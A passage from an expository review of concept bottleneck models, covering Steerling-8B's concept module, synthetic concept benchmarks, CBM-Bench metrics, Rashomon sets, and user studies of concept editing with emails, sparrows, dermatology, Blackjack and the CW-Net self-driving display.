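Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a word's score that comes from concepts. They add the sizes of the labelled and discovered contributions, then divide by the sum of the sizes of all three contributions, including the residual. The share averaged 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after further training and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions.

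The share doesn't separate labelled concepts from discovered ones. For "withdraw", it is (1.8 + 0.6)/2.6, or 92%, and it would be the same if the labelled concept contributed 0.6 and the discovered ones 1.8. The share also ignores signs. If the concepts contribute +3 and −2 and the residual +1, the concepts' share is 83%, although the residual equals half of the final score of 2.

The module makes it possible to see and change parts of the network's output, but it isn't a bottleneck. The residual contains everything the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to h and the head receives the network's full output. The technical report therefore contradicts Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, which says the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

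*Steerling-8B*, an outside forum post, raises the concern that the model could look interpretable without its concepts affecting its decisions. The concepts affect the scores because the head adds their contributions directly. However, each name may not describe everything its concept contributes, and the other parts may contain the same information. The measure of correlation between labelled and discovered concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training. The report's text describes the change as a decrease, but its table and its mention of "more overlap" both point to a rise.

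Guide Labs reported all these results for Steerling-8B itself. The company has released code for running the model but not for training it, so outsiders can test the finished model's concepts but can't easily repeat the training.

### Scale and cost

Steerling-8B's main training run took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. The concept module accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters. The base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. It beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but was well behind OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five similar models.

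The other models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute and used different data, so these gaps don't show how much the concept module itself reduces performance. To compare more fairly, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module, and concluded that the reduction does not grow with scale. The listed compute budgets for models with concepts differ by a factor of only about 31, although the report describes the tests as covering three orders of magnitude, and the largest budget is about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's. The module also makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which puts them at a disadvantage and makes the trend look better for larger ones. It is therefore still uncertain how much the module reduces performance at 8 billion parameters.

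### Why open-ended text is harder to test

When a model chooses from a fixed set of classes, a good list of concepts can capture almost everything in the input that helps predict the answer. In open-ended text, the model has to predict the next token, and the preceding words nearly always add information beyond the concepts.

Suppose the next word in a passage about banking is equally likely to be "withdraw", "deposit", "the" or "to". Someone who knows only the concept has 2 bits of uncertainty about that word. Someone who also reads "We need to" can rule out "the" and "to", leaving 1 bit. The input has therefore added 1 bit of information. More labels for grammar, names and spelling would reduce the uncertainty, but a list that determined every word would be nearly as complicated as the text.

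Using true labels also creates a timing problem, because Steerling-8B's labels describe a whole passage, including words the model has not yet written. A head that receives the label "cash withdrawals" may predict "withdraw" because the label reveals the word. A wrong prediction also doesn't show that a concept is missing, since several continuations can be equally good.

The unlabelled part matters so much because it has to supply most of the wording, and this gives it room to carry the labelled concepts too. Setting a "toxic" concept to 0 does not stop unlabelled units from making insults more likely. Removing the unlabelled part isn't practical either. When Madsen and colleagues removed just the residual from a smaller model, its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a passage fell from about 36% to 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. The discovered concepts were still in place, so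 the labelled ones alone would probably have done worse.

A builder can still test one narrow decision at a time, such as whether a reply contains medical advice. This is a classification problem, so the builder can compare heads as usual. To check whether steering is reliable, the builder can train a new, non-linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled part alone. If the classifier succeeds, changing the labelled concept may leave a copy of the same information in the unlabelled part.

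## Benchmarks with known concepts

When a concept-based model does badly on real data, the cause is often unclear. If corrections don't help a bird classifier, the labels may be wrong, the concept list may be incomplete, or the encoder may be leaking. With a generated dataset, the builder knows the rule that links concepts to answers and can change one condition at a time. *Measuring What Matters* provides two generators for such datasets. Its review of 123 papers found that 72 used CUB, and that each of the ten most common datasets had at least one known problem, such as missing or subjective concept labels.

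### Sorting robots into Glorps and Drents

The first generator draws cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A robot's type depends on a score that starts at −16.5. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears add 6 points each, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. The probability that the robot is a Glorp is 1/(1 + e^(−4.2 × score)).

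A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head and none of the other features scores 18 − 16.5 = 1.5, so it is a Glorp with 99.8% probability. If it also has knees, the score drops to −1.5 and it is almost certainly a Drent.

The generator can produce images, tables of true concept values, or written descriptions. Researchers can also vary the image resolution, how common each body part is, how finely the concepts divide each part, how many labels are wrong or missing, and who supplies the corrections.

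In the main experiment, the images were so small that the encoder detected knees no better than chance. The training images showed six kinds of feet, and the test images showed ten. The experiment compared two concept lists. One had a single concept for pointy or flat feet, as in the true rule. The other had a separate concept for each of the six kinds of feet, as annotators might write after looking at the training images.

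| Model | Before corrections | After correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, concepts from the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Bottleneck, concepts from the training images | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| End-to-end | 88% | – |

With the second list and every concept corrected, the model correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with new feet. All six foot concepts are 0 for a new kind of foot, so a person cannot enter that the foot is pointy.

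A Concept Embedding Model, whose vectors can carry unlabelled information, came closest to closing this gap but did not beat the end-to-end model. A classifier trained on robots with new feet could identify the missing foot shape from these vectors with 99% accuracy, so the vectors did contain it. Classifiers trained on familiar feet reached only 30% to 90%, depending on the training run. Unlabelled information is therefore not a reliable substitute for a missing concept when new cases differ from the training data.

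### Experts who are wrong about knees

The team also compared corrections from a simulated expert, which was 80% accurate on every concept, with corrections from a language model, which had about the same average accuracy but was no better than chance on knees. With at most one correction per robot, the expert's corrections raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, while the language model's lowered it to 83.9%. When the team swapped only their answers about knees, accuracy was 84.0% with the expert's corrections and 88.5% with the language model's. A person's average accuracy therefore matters less than their accuracy on the concepts that the encoder gets wrong.

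A plausible restriction on the head can make corrections less useful. Both types of robot can have knees, so a builder might forbid the head from treating knees as evidence against "Glorp". Training then gives knees a weight of 0. This made the model more accurate before corrections, because it stopped relying on a concept it couldn't detect, but correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8.

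### Giving a model its own answers

When the concept lists or labels came from other models, correcting the concepts to their true values usually made the answers worse. To find out why, the team instead replaced the predicted concepts with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. This should change nothing if the head uses only the yes-or-no answers. But for a label-free model with concepts written by a language model, accuracy on the selected robots fell by 7.8 points, exactly as much as with the true values.

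The team attributes the drop to leakage, though part of it could come from the percentile method used to set replacement values for label-free models. In either case, the builder learns from the test that corrections are unsafe, without needing concept labels.

The same contrast appeared with real images. On photographs of 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered the accuracy of a label-free model from 84.8% to 44.5%.

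### Checking Sudoku boards

The second generator tests automation. It produces images of completed Sudoku boards, half of them valid. The 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The model answers when it is confident enough to meet a target of 99% accuracy, and leaves the other boards to a person. The work saved is

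share of boards the model answers − average share of concepts a person checks per board.

Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 boards on its own. A person checks 3 of the 27 concepts on each of the other 20, which lets the model answer 7 more. The person's checks cost 0.2 × 3/27 ≈ 2%, so the work saved is 87% − 2% = 85%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Work saved | Legible digits | Digits that are hard to read |
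|---|---|---|
| End-to-end model | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Bottleneck, no checks | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Bottleneck, up to 3 checks per deferred board | 81.9% | 66.6% |
| Bottleneck, up to 27 checks per deferred board | 74.5% | 66.6% |

The gap between the two kinds of model is partly due to their design. The bottleneck model's encoder is built to combine the digits in each row, column and block, which is where the rules apply. The end-to-end model had to learn these groupings from 600 boards.

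With legible digits, the three bottleneck rows differ little compared with the variation between training runs. Some boards remain unresolved even after a person has checked all 27 concepts, even though that person then knows the answer. This happens because the learned head's predictions remained uncertain for invalid boards that break only a few rules. When the rule is known, the builder can write the head by hand. In a test with 30% of the training answers flipped, a hand-written head lost no accuracy, a learned head lost about 5 points, and an end-to-end model lost about 20.

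As with long logic rules, small concept errors add up on these boards. Concept accuracy fell from 97.5% with legible digits to 92.3% with hard-to-read digits, while the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. If the errors were independent, they would have affected about 50% and 89% of boards. They cluster because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once.

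### What CBM-Bench measures

*CBM-Bench* uses real photographs instead and measures several properties of each model besides accuracy:

| Measure | What it records | Used for models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The CTL score | With concept labels |
| Purity | How much better each true concept matches its closest predicted concept than the next closest | With concept labels |
| Grounding | Whether the pixels that influence a concept lie in the right region | With concept labels |
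| Coherence | Whether those pixels look alike from one image to the next | With or without |
| Output completeness | Whether a few concepts determine the answer | With or without |
| Visual polysemanticity | How many concepts respond to several visually distinct things | Without |
| Dictionary disentanglement | Whether the patterns a sparse autoencoder learns are distinct from one another | Without |

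The benchmark gives no overall ranking. Among the models with concept labels, the hard ones had the highest purity and almost no leakage, but they were often less accurate. The accuracy gap was largest on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 kinds of object. A head trained on the true concept labels reached about 12% accuracy there, while the hard models scored 9–10% and the others 71–75%. Most of the other models' accuracy must therefore come from information outside the concepts. One of these is the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, which scored 72% even though its training penalises such information.

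Grounding was poor in every model. With Grad-CAM, the main method for tracing influence, only 26–40% of the influence on a bird concept fell inside the marked region. On Pascal-Part, which labels small parts of objects, the figure was 6–7%. Small regions tend to score low, because if influence were spread evenly over an image, a region's score would equal its share of the area. On CUB, the ranking of the six models also depended heavily on the method, with an average correlation of just 0.16 between the rankings from three methods.

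A more direct test uses synthetic bird images with one attribute replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which suggests that they had memorised the usual attributes of each species.

Among the models without concept labels, CFM and MSAE generally had the fewest concepts that mixed visually distinct things. Both use sparse autoencoders that learn patterns at several levels of detail. On 5,000 everyday photographs, 33% of CFM's concepts were mixed, compared with 65% for SALF-CBM, the worst of the five models.

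### Deleting and inserting four concepts

To measure output completeness, the benchmark ranks the concepts by how much setting each one to 0 changes the score of the correct class. It then removes them in that order and records the accuracy after each step. The insertion test starts with every concept at 0 and restores them in the same order.

Suppose that every hawk has a hooked bill, a striped breast, a long tail and brown wings, and that a model answers "hawk" when its score is above 0. Head A gives these concepts weights of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and head B gives each a weight of 2. Both then subtract 3. These are the scores for a photograph of a hawk:

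| Concepts deleted or inserted | A, deleting | A, inserting | B, deleting | B, inserting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | −3 | 5 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | −3 | 4.5 | −3 | 5 |

Head A's accuracy on hawks is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 during deletion and 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 during insertion. Joining these points with straight lines, on a horizontal axis from 0 to 1, gives areas under the curves of 0.375 and 0.875. Both areas are 0.625 for head B. A lower deletion area and a higher insertion area are better on this benchmark, so head A does better than head B on both.

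Yet the two heads are equally accurate with all four concepts. The test measures how concentrated the evidence is, not whether the concept labels are sufficient. Low accuracy can also produce a misleadingly good deletion score. On PartImageNet, the hard models had the best deletion areas, about 0.01, but they started at only 9–10% accuracy, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Interpreting the deletion and insertion areas therefore requires knowing the model's initial accuracy.

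### Hiding the tail and hiding the head

A detector for "red tail" should respond when someone covers the tail and ignore a covered head. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, turned this into a test:

1. Record the predicted probability of a concept.
2. Black out the part of the image that shows it, and record how much the probability changes.
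3. Restore that part, black out the region of an unrelated concept, and record the change again.
4. Average both changes over many images and concepts.

A concept detector's output should change more when the relevant part of the image is hidden than when an unrelated part is. For example, the probability of "red tail" might fall from 0.90 to 0.40 when the tail is hidden but only to 0.85 when the head is hidden, giving changes of 0.50 and 0.05. On CUB, the average changes were 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for unrelated parts. The detectors could often predict the colour of a hidden tail from the rest of the bird, in line with Saralajew and colleagues' results. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095.

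The CUB averages include many attributes that the bird doesn't have. Hiding the tail of a brown bird should hardly change a "red tail" probability that is already near 0, so a builder should also calculate the averages for only the attributes that are present.

Correlated concepts can't be the whole explanation. Raman and colleagues also generated images in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others. Detectors with seven layers identified every shape correctly. But the most damaging changes the team could find outside a shape's own region moved the average prediction by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shallower detectors were generally less vulnerable. Weight penalties, early stopping and training on altered images did not solve the problem without lowering accuracy.

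A milder test compares predictions for images that share a concept's true value but differ in other ways. These predictions became more consistent as the training data covered more combinations of concepts. For birds, that means including unusual individuals and labelling what each photograph actually shows.

### Ten equally accurate models

Models with the same accuracy can use their concepts differently. A reference model's Rashomon set is all the models that perform nearly as well as it does. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds each model's share of wrong answers to its share of wrong concepts, and accepts any model whose total on validation data is at most 0.03 above the reference model's. If the reference model gets 8% of answers and 5% of concepts wrong, the limit is 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.16,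 so a model that gets 9% and 6% wrong qualifies with a total of 0.15.

The team trains ten models together on one fixed image network. Each model has its own small adapter, concept layer and linear head. Training reduces the largest answer loss and the largest concept loss among the ten, and penalises models for giving the same image similar concept scores.

Models can differ in this way and still predict that the same concepts are present. Scores of (4, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 4, −0.5) both mean "present, present, absent", but the head receives the highest score for a different concept in each case. Converting the scores to binary values would remove that difference.

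The team listed the ten most influential concepts in each model trained on animal photographs with 85 attributes. The ten lists contained 59 different concepts, compared with 43 for ordinary models trained from different random starting points. One model recognised beavers mostly by features they lack, such as stripes, while another relied on chewing teeth and small size. When the team reversed the same five concept predictions for tigers, accuracy on tigers fell by between 0 and 99.5 points, depending on the model. Leakage scores were slightly lower than without the similarity penalty, so the variety did not come from extra leakage.

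A builder can use this variety to choose a model without retraining:

1. Before looking at the models, write down what matters besides accuracy, such as avoiding background concepts or treating groups equally.
2. Discard any model outside the accuracy limit.
3. Ask an expert to review the main concepts for each class. One model used "jungle" to recognise deer, for example, while another relied on it less.
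4. Compare the remaining models on the written criteria, then test the chosen one on new data.

On CelebA, the ten models were about equally accurate, but they detected wavy hair at different rates for younger and older people who had it. The gap ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. Feng and colleagues describe the fairest model as improving fairness without losing accuracy. That is a little optimistic because the smallest of ten measured gaps is probably partly luck, so the last step needs new data. The team also warns against choosing whichever model best suits an argument and suggests reporting all ten.

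Training all ten together used 2.8 GiB of memory instead of about 36 GiB on CUB, but took 251 passes through the data instead of 46.

### Checks for a trained model

| Check | Warning sign | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with the best head trained on true concept labels | The model is clearly more accurate | Leakage or a side channel supplies the answer |
| Replace concept values with the model's own rounded answers | Accuracy falls | The head relies on more than the yes-or-no values, or the replacement values don't suit it |
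| Correct every concept, then compare accuracy across subgroups | One subgroup stays inaccurate | The concept list has a gap |
| Measure the accuracy of people's corrections for each concept | People are wrong about the same concepts as the encoder | Corrections will add little |
| Hide the relevant part of an image, then an unrelated part | Both change the prediction about equally | The detector uses the wrong evidence |
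| Count the examples with at least one wrong concept | The share is high despite good concept accuracy | Small errors will spoil a rule that needs every concept |
| Train several models and compare their main concepts | The lists differ while accuracy stays the same | The explanation depends on which model the builder happened to train |

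## Phishing emails, sparrows and self-driving cars as tests with people

A model can pass all of these checks and still not help the person using it. Most experiments only simulate corrections, but real users overlook concepts, misjudge them or don't bother to change them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, published in September 2026, tested the models with 705 people.

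### Ten items and four kinds of help

In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected people to be familiar with emails but to find concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone" debatable. They expected the sparrows to be unfamiliar but concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat" to be clear. Each model had six concepts, three pointing to each answer.

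Each participant received one of four kinds of help:

- No help.
- The model's answer.
- The answer and six boxes, blue for each concept that the model had detected and grey for the rest.
- The same display with clickable boxes. Clicking a box changed the concept and updated the answer.

Each participant classified ten items, which the researchers chose so that the model was right about eight. Participants did not find out whether their own answers were right.

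The researchers trained the encoder and the linear head independently, the training scheme that benefited most from simulated corrections. They trained the bird encoder on photographs of other species, so it couldn't predict the concepts by recognising the two sparrows. For the test, they checked the labels by hand and picked photographs in which all six concepts were visible, which would rarely be true of a birdwatcher's own photographs.

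The encoder gives each concept a value between −1 and 1. Clicking a concept's box replaces this value with the opposite extreme, so −0.5 becomes 1, and a second click restores −0.5. Users can overrule the model, but they can't confirm that a concept is absent by changing −0.5 to −1. The boxes also don't show how strongly the model detected each concept, and the instructions included a warning that two items with identical boxes could get different answers.

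### What the concepts added

| Help | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none. For sparrows, both displays with concepts were significantly better than no help, but the answer alone was not (p = .512). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05.

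In a direct comparison, editable concepts had no significant advantage over the model's answer alone for either emails (p = 1) or sparrows (p = .637). The best groups scored only about three points above the 80% that anyone would have scored by copying the model.

When the model was right about a sparrow, people with help were right 85–90% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. When the model was wrong, the published averages imply that people without help were right about 69% of the time, compared with about 55% for those who saw only the answer, 50% for those who saw fixed concepts and 60% for those who saw editable concepts. These differences suggest that some people followed the model when it was wrong, but they were not significant, and each person saw only two photographs that the model got wrong.

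Concepts helped people somewhat when the answer they were shown for an email was wrong. People who saw fixed concepts classified 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = .047).

### Who edited and whether it helped

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did: 31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study. These are the averages for everyone who had editable concepts:

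| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Edits per person over ten items | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Share of wrong concept values that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Share of correct concept values that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items with at least one edit | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items without edits | 83% | 79% |

People mostly edited where the model had made a mistake, but they left two thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts unchanged. For emails, it was often unclear whether a concept value was wrong. When two of the researchers labelled the test items independently, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. In a larger test, the email encoder detected only 7% of the emails that encouraged readers to open an attachment, although the model classified 92% of all emails correctly.

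For sparrows, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86% when the researchers excluded people who never edited the concepts, which was significantly higher than the 79% with the answer alone (p = .049). This comparison is the main evidence for the paper's claim that editable concepts can improve on an unexplained answer.

Self-selection could bias the comparison, because people who chose to edit may have been more careful to begin with. The figures imply that the excluded people averaged about 77%. The answer-only group probably contained similar people, but the researchers couldn't exclude them because they had no boxes to ignore. A gap could therefore appear even if editing had no effect.

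The researchers reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement for emails. Their supplement weakens this reply. The odds of classifying an email correctly with editable concepts were 1.65 times the odds without help when everyone was included, and 2.04 times after the exclusion. People who edited email concepts were therefore more accurate than those who never did, even though accuracy was no higher on the emails they edited, a pattern that self-selection would produce.

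The higher accuracy on sparrows whose boxes people edited, 88% compared with 79%, is better evidence because the analysis accounted for differences between people and between photographs. But people still chose which items to edit. The instructions also asked them to make the boxes match their own view even when they agreed with the answer, so some edits may only record a decision they had already made. A cleaner test would make the boxes clickable on a random half of each person's items.

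Another weakness of the sparrow study is that the researchers excluded 38% of its participants, compared with 9% in the email study, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed, 130 were in the group without help and only nine were in the group with editable concepts. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, though the results were the same for those 400 alone. The people who remained in the group without help were probably unusually attentive, which would make the model look less useful than it was.

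### Effects on confidence and trust

The kind of help made no significant difference to people's confidence in their email answers. For sparrows, people were significantly more confident with editable concepts (median 4 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without help (median 3). No other difference in confidence between groups was significant.

Participants who had the model's help also rated eight statements about trust, and overall trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of help in either study. After the researchers excluded people who never edited, ratings differed for one statement, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user." On a seven-point scale, people who edited gave it a median rating of 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 in the answer-only groups. The statement was true of the test items, on which the model scored 80% and people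 without help scored 73–76%. If editing caused the lower ratings, it reduced trust that was justified.

Visible mistakes in the concepts may also lead people to reject the model's correct answers. Among sparrows that the model had classified correctly, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds that a person answered correctly by 0.72 when the concepts were fixed and by 1.21 when they were editable. The difference between these effects was barely significant (p = .042), neither effect was significant alone, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

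### Three conditions from two tasks

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* concludes that these models are most likely to help when users are unsure of the answer, the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and users actively edit them. All three conditions are plausible, but two tasks are too few to establish each one separately.

Editing seemed to work better in the sparrow task, which could be because the question was less familiar or because the concepts were clearer. The tasks also differed in other ways; for example, one used text and the other images. To separate the effects of familiarity and clarity, researchers would also need to test a familiar task with clear concepts and an unfamiliar one with debatable concepts.

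Even the difference in difficulty between the email and sparrow tasks was mostly in how confident people felt. They gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their email answers and 12% of their sparrow answers, but their accuracy without help was similar on both tasks. The third condition depends on the comparison that excluded people who never edited, so it has the same self-selection problem.

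### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

An earlier experiment with experts also found little benefit from editing concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. The images showed either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The experts saw the model's answer and its concepts, and could change each concept with a slider. One of two groups also saw heatmaps of the image regions behind each concept.

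The model classified 70% of the images correctly. The seven experts who edited concepts averaged 78.6% accuracy, and the five who did not averaged 78.0% (p = .46). With so few people, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Every expert also had the model's help throughout, so the results can't show whether the model was useful.

Only 14 of the experts' 93 edits changed the model's answer. The images came from SkinCon, whose concepts may leave out too much, as Shin and colleagues suspected. Making corrections is a poor use of an expert's time if the answer depends largely on something else.

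Furby and colleagues also had 104 people without special expertise play Blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. Half of the eight groups had an accurate model and half had a deliberately weakened one, with test accuracies of 99% and 81%. These are the averages for how often players chose the best move:

| Help | Accurate model | Weakened model |
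|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Recommendation and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, players who edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts, players who did not edit | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Seeing the concepts improved accuracy significantly (one-sided p = .042), but editing them did not. Each group had only 13 people, so the last two rows compare very small numbers of players. Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves for which they edited concepts and 77.1% of the others. More agreement is useful only if the model is right, and Furby and colleagues warn that editing can lead people to trust the model too much.

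People's edits usually made the concepts more accurate, but they improved the answers of only the weakened model. Furby and colleagues suggest this is because the models weigh concepts differently from people. The way people used the sliders may also have contributed. The team classified 160 of the 243 edits in the Blackjack study as adjustments, which included repeated changes to one concept and values between "absent" and "present". Many players were probably exploring how the model reacted, so its answer after their last edit is a poor test of whether corrections work.

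The sliders encouraged this kind of exploration. It's hard to know what a setting of 0.4 means for a concept like whether the dealer has more than one card. The email and sparrow studies avoided this problem by using boxes with only two states.

### How many concepts people can use

The email and sparrow studies used only six concepts to keep the displays manageable, citing *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). That paper reports a test with 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked the ones they could see in the photograph. Each mark changed the scores for four kinds of scene, such as "bedroom". Participants then guessed which scene a separate, already trained model had predicted. Another group saw example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

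| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Accuracy at predicting the model's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the groups with concepts, the last row is calculated as if people choose the scene with the highest score. Someone guessing would be right 25% of the time.

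When given longer lists of concepts, people missed more of them and spent less time on each, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight. Longer lists barely affected their predictions of the model's answer. Concepts had little advantage over examples, which took people less time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit mainly on which length people preferred after seeing how many of the model's predictions each length explained: 28% chose eight concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. In the recognition test, which stopped at 32 concepts, people's results declined gradually from eight onwards, with no sudden drop at 32. Eight is therefore a safer starting point for a task that depends on careful checking.

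The limit applies to the concepts a person has to read for one decision, so a model can have more in total. A sparse head can select from thousands of concepts and display the five that matter most for an answer. Corrections are harder to shorten, because a concept the model failed to detect may not be among those five. At 1.4 seconds each, checking all 112 bird attributes would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph, and people would probably still miss many of them. An interface can avoid most of this work by having people check only a few well-chosen concepts.

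### CW-Net and the car that stopped for a cyclist

A safety driver in a self-driving car has no time to edit concepts, but needs to know when the car might make a mistake. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) for this purpose in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

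CW-Net adds a concept layer to an existing planner, the neural network that decides where the car should go. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how it works:

1. The planner turns data from the car's cameras and laser sensors into an internal summary of the scene.
2. A concept classifier uses the summary to predict concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
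3. The last part of the planner uses these predictions to choose the car's path.
4. A screen shows the concepts to the driver in real time.

The team trained the classifier on 130 million driving scenes with concept labels, and trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions. The 2024 versions had only eight or ten concepts. Tomov (2026), one of the Motional researchers, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that driving performance differed by less than 1% in tests against leading driving algorithms.

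Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner acts only on the concepts. The concept values do affect the car's decisions, but they may also leak other information about the scene, which would help explain how the planner drives so well with so few concepts.

On a private test track, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. This mistake was useful because it showed why the planner had stopped, whereas a user of a bird classifier would want to correct such a mistake.

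The car also stopped for a cyclist when a separate emergency system applied the brakes. The experimental planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The stop seemed to show that the planner had responded to the cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more cautious. The researchers later found that the planner wasn't set up to use information about cyclists, although the car's sensors had detected this one.

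A third event, in which the display showed "close to another vehicle", is weaker evidence. Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net whose concepts do not drive the car's decisions, so there was not the same guarantee that the display showed why the car acted as it did.

These events show how a display can correct a driver's explanation, but a few of them on a track aren't enough to measure how much better people become at predicting the car. The 2024 paper includes an online study of 120 people, but it measured how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first explanation, and someone who learns that the cone was not the cause may still not know when the car will stop next.

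The version in *Nature* tests more directly whether people can predict the car's behaviour. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes an online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another with 99 people that compared showing concepts with showing information about speed and steering. People who saw the concepts made better predictions, including in surprising situations. MIT News calls the improvement significant but does not give its size.

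The study of 99 people used road recordings from a car driven by a person, so it did not test how people use the display while the planner is in control. The Rundown also reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that the researchers tested only one type of planner in a limited number of situations. This delay matters more than it would in the email and sparrow studies, because a driver who takes several seconds to read "close to cyclist: 10%" may understand the problem too late to brake.
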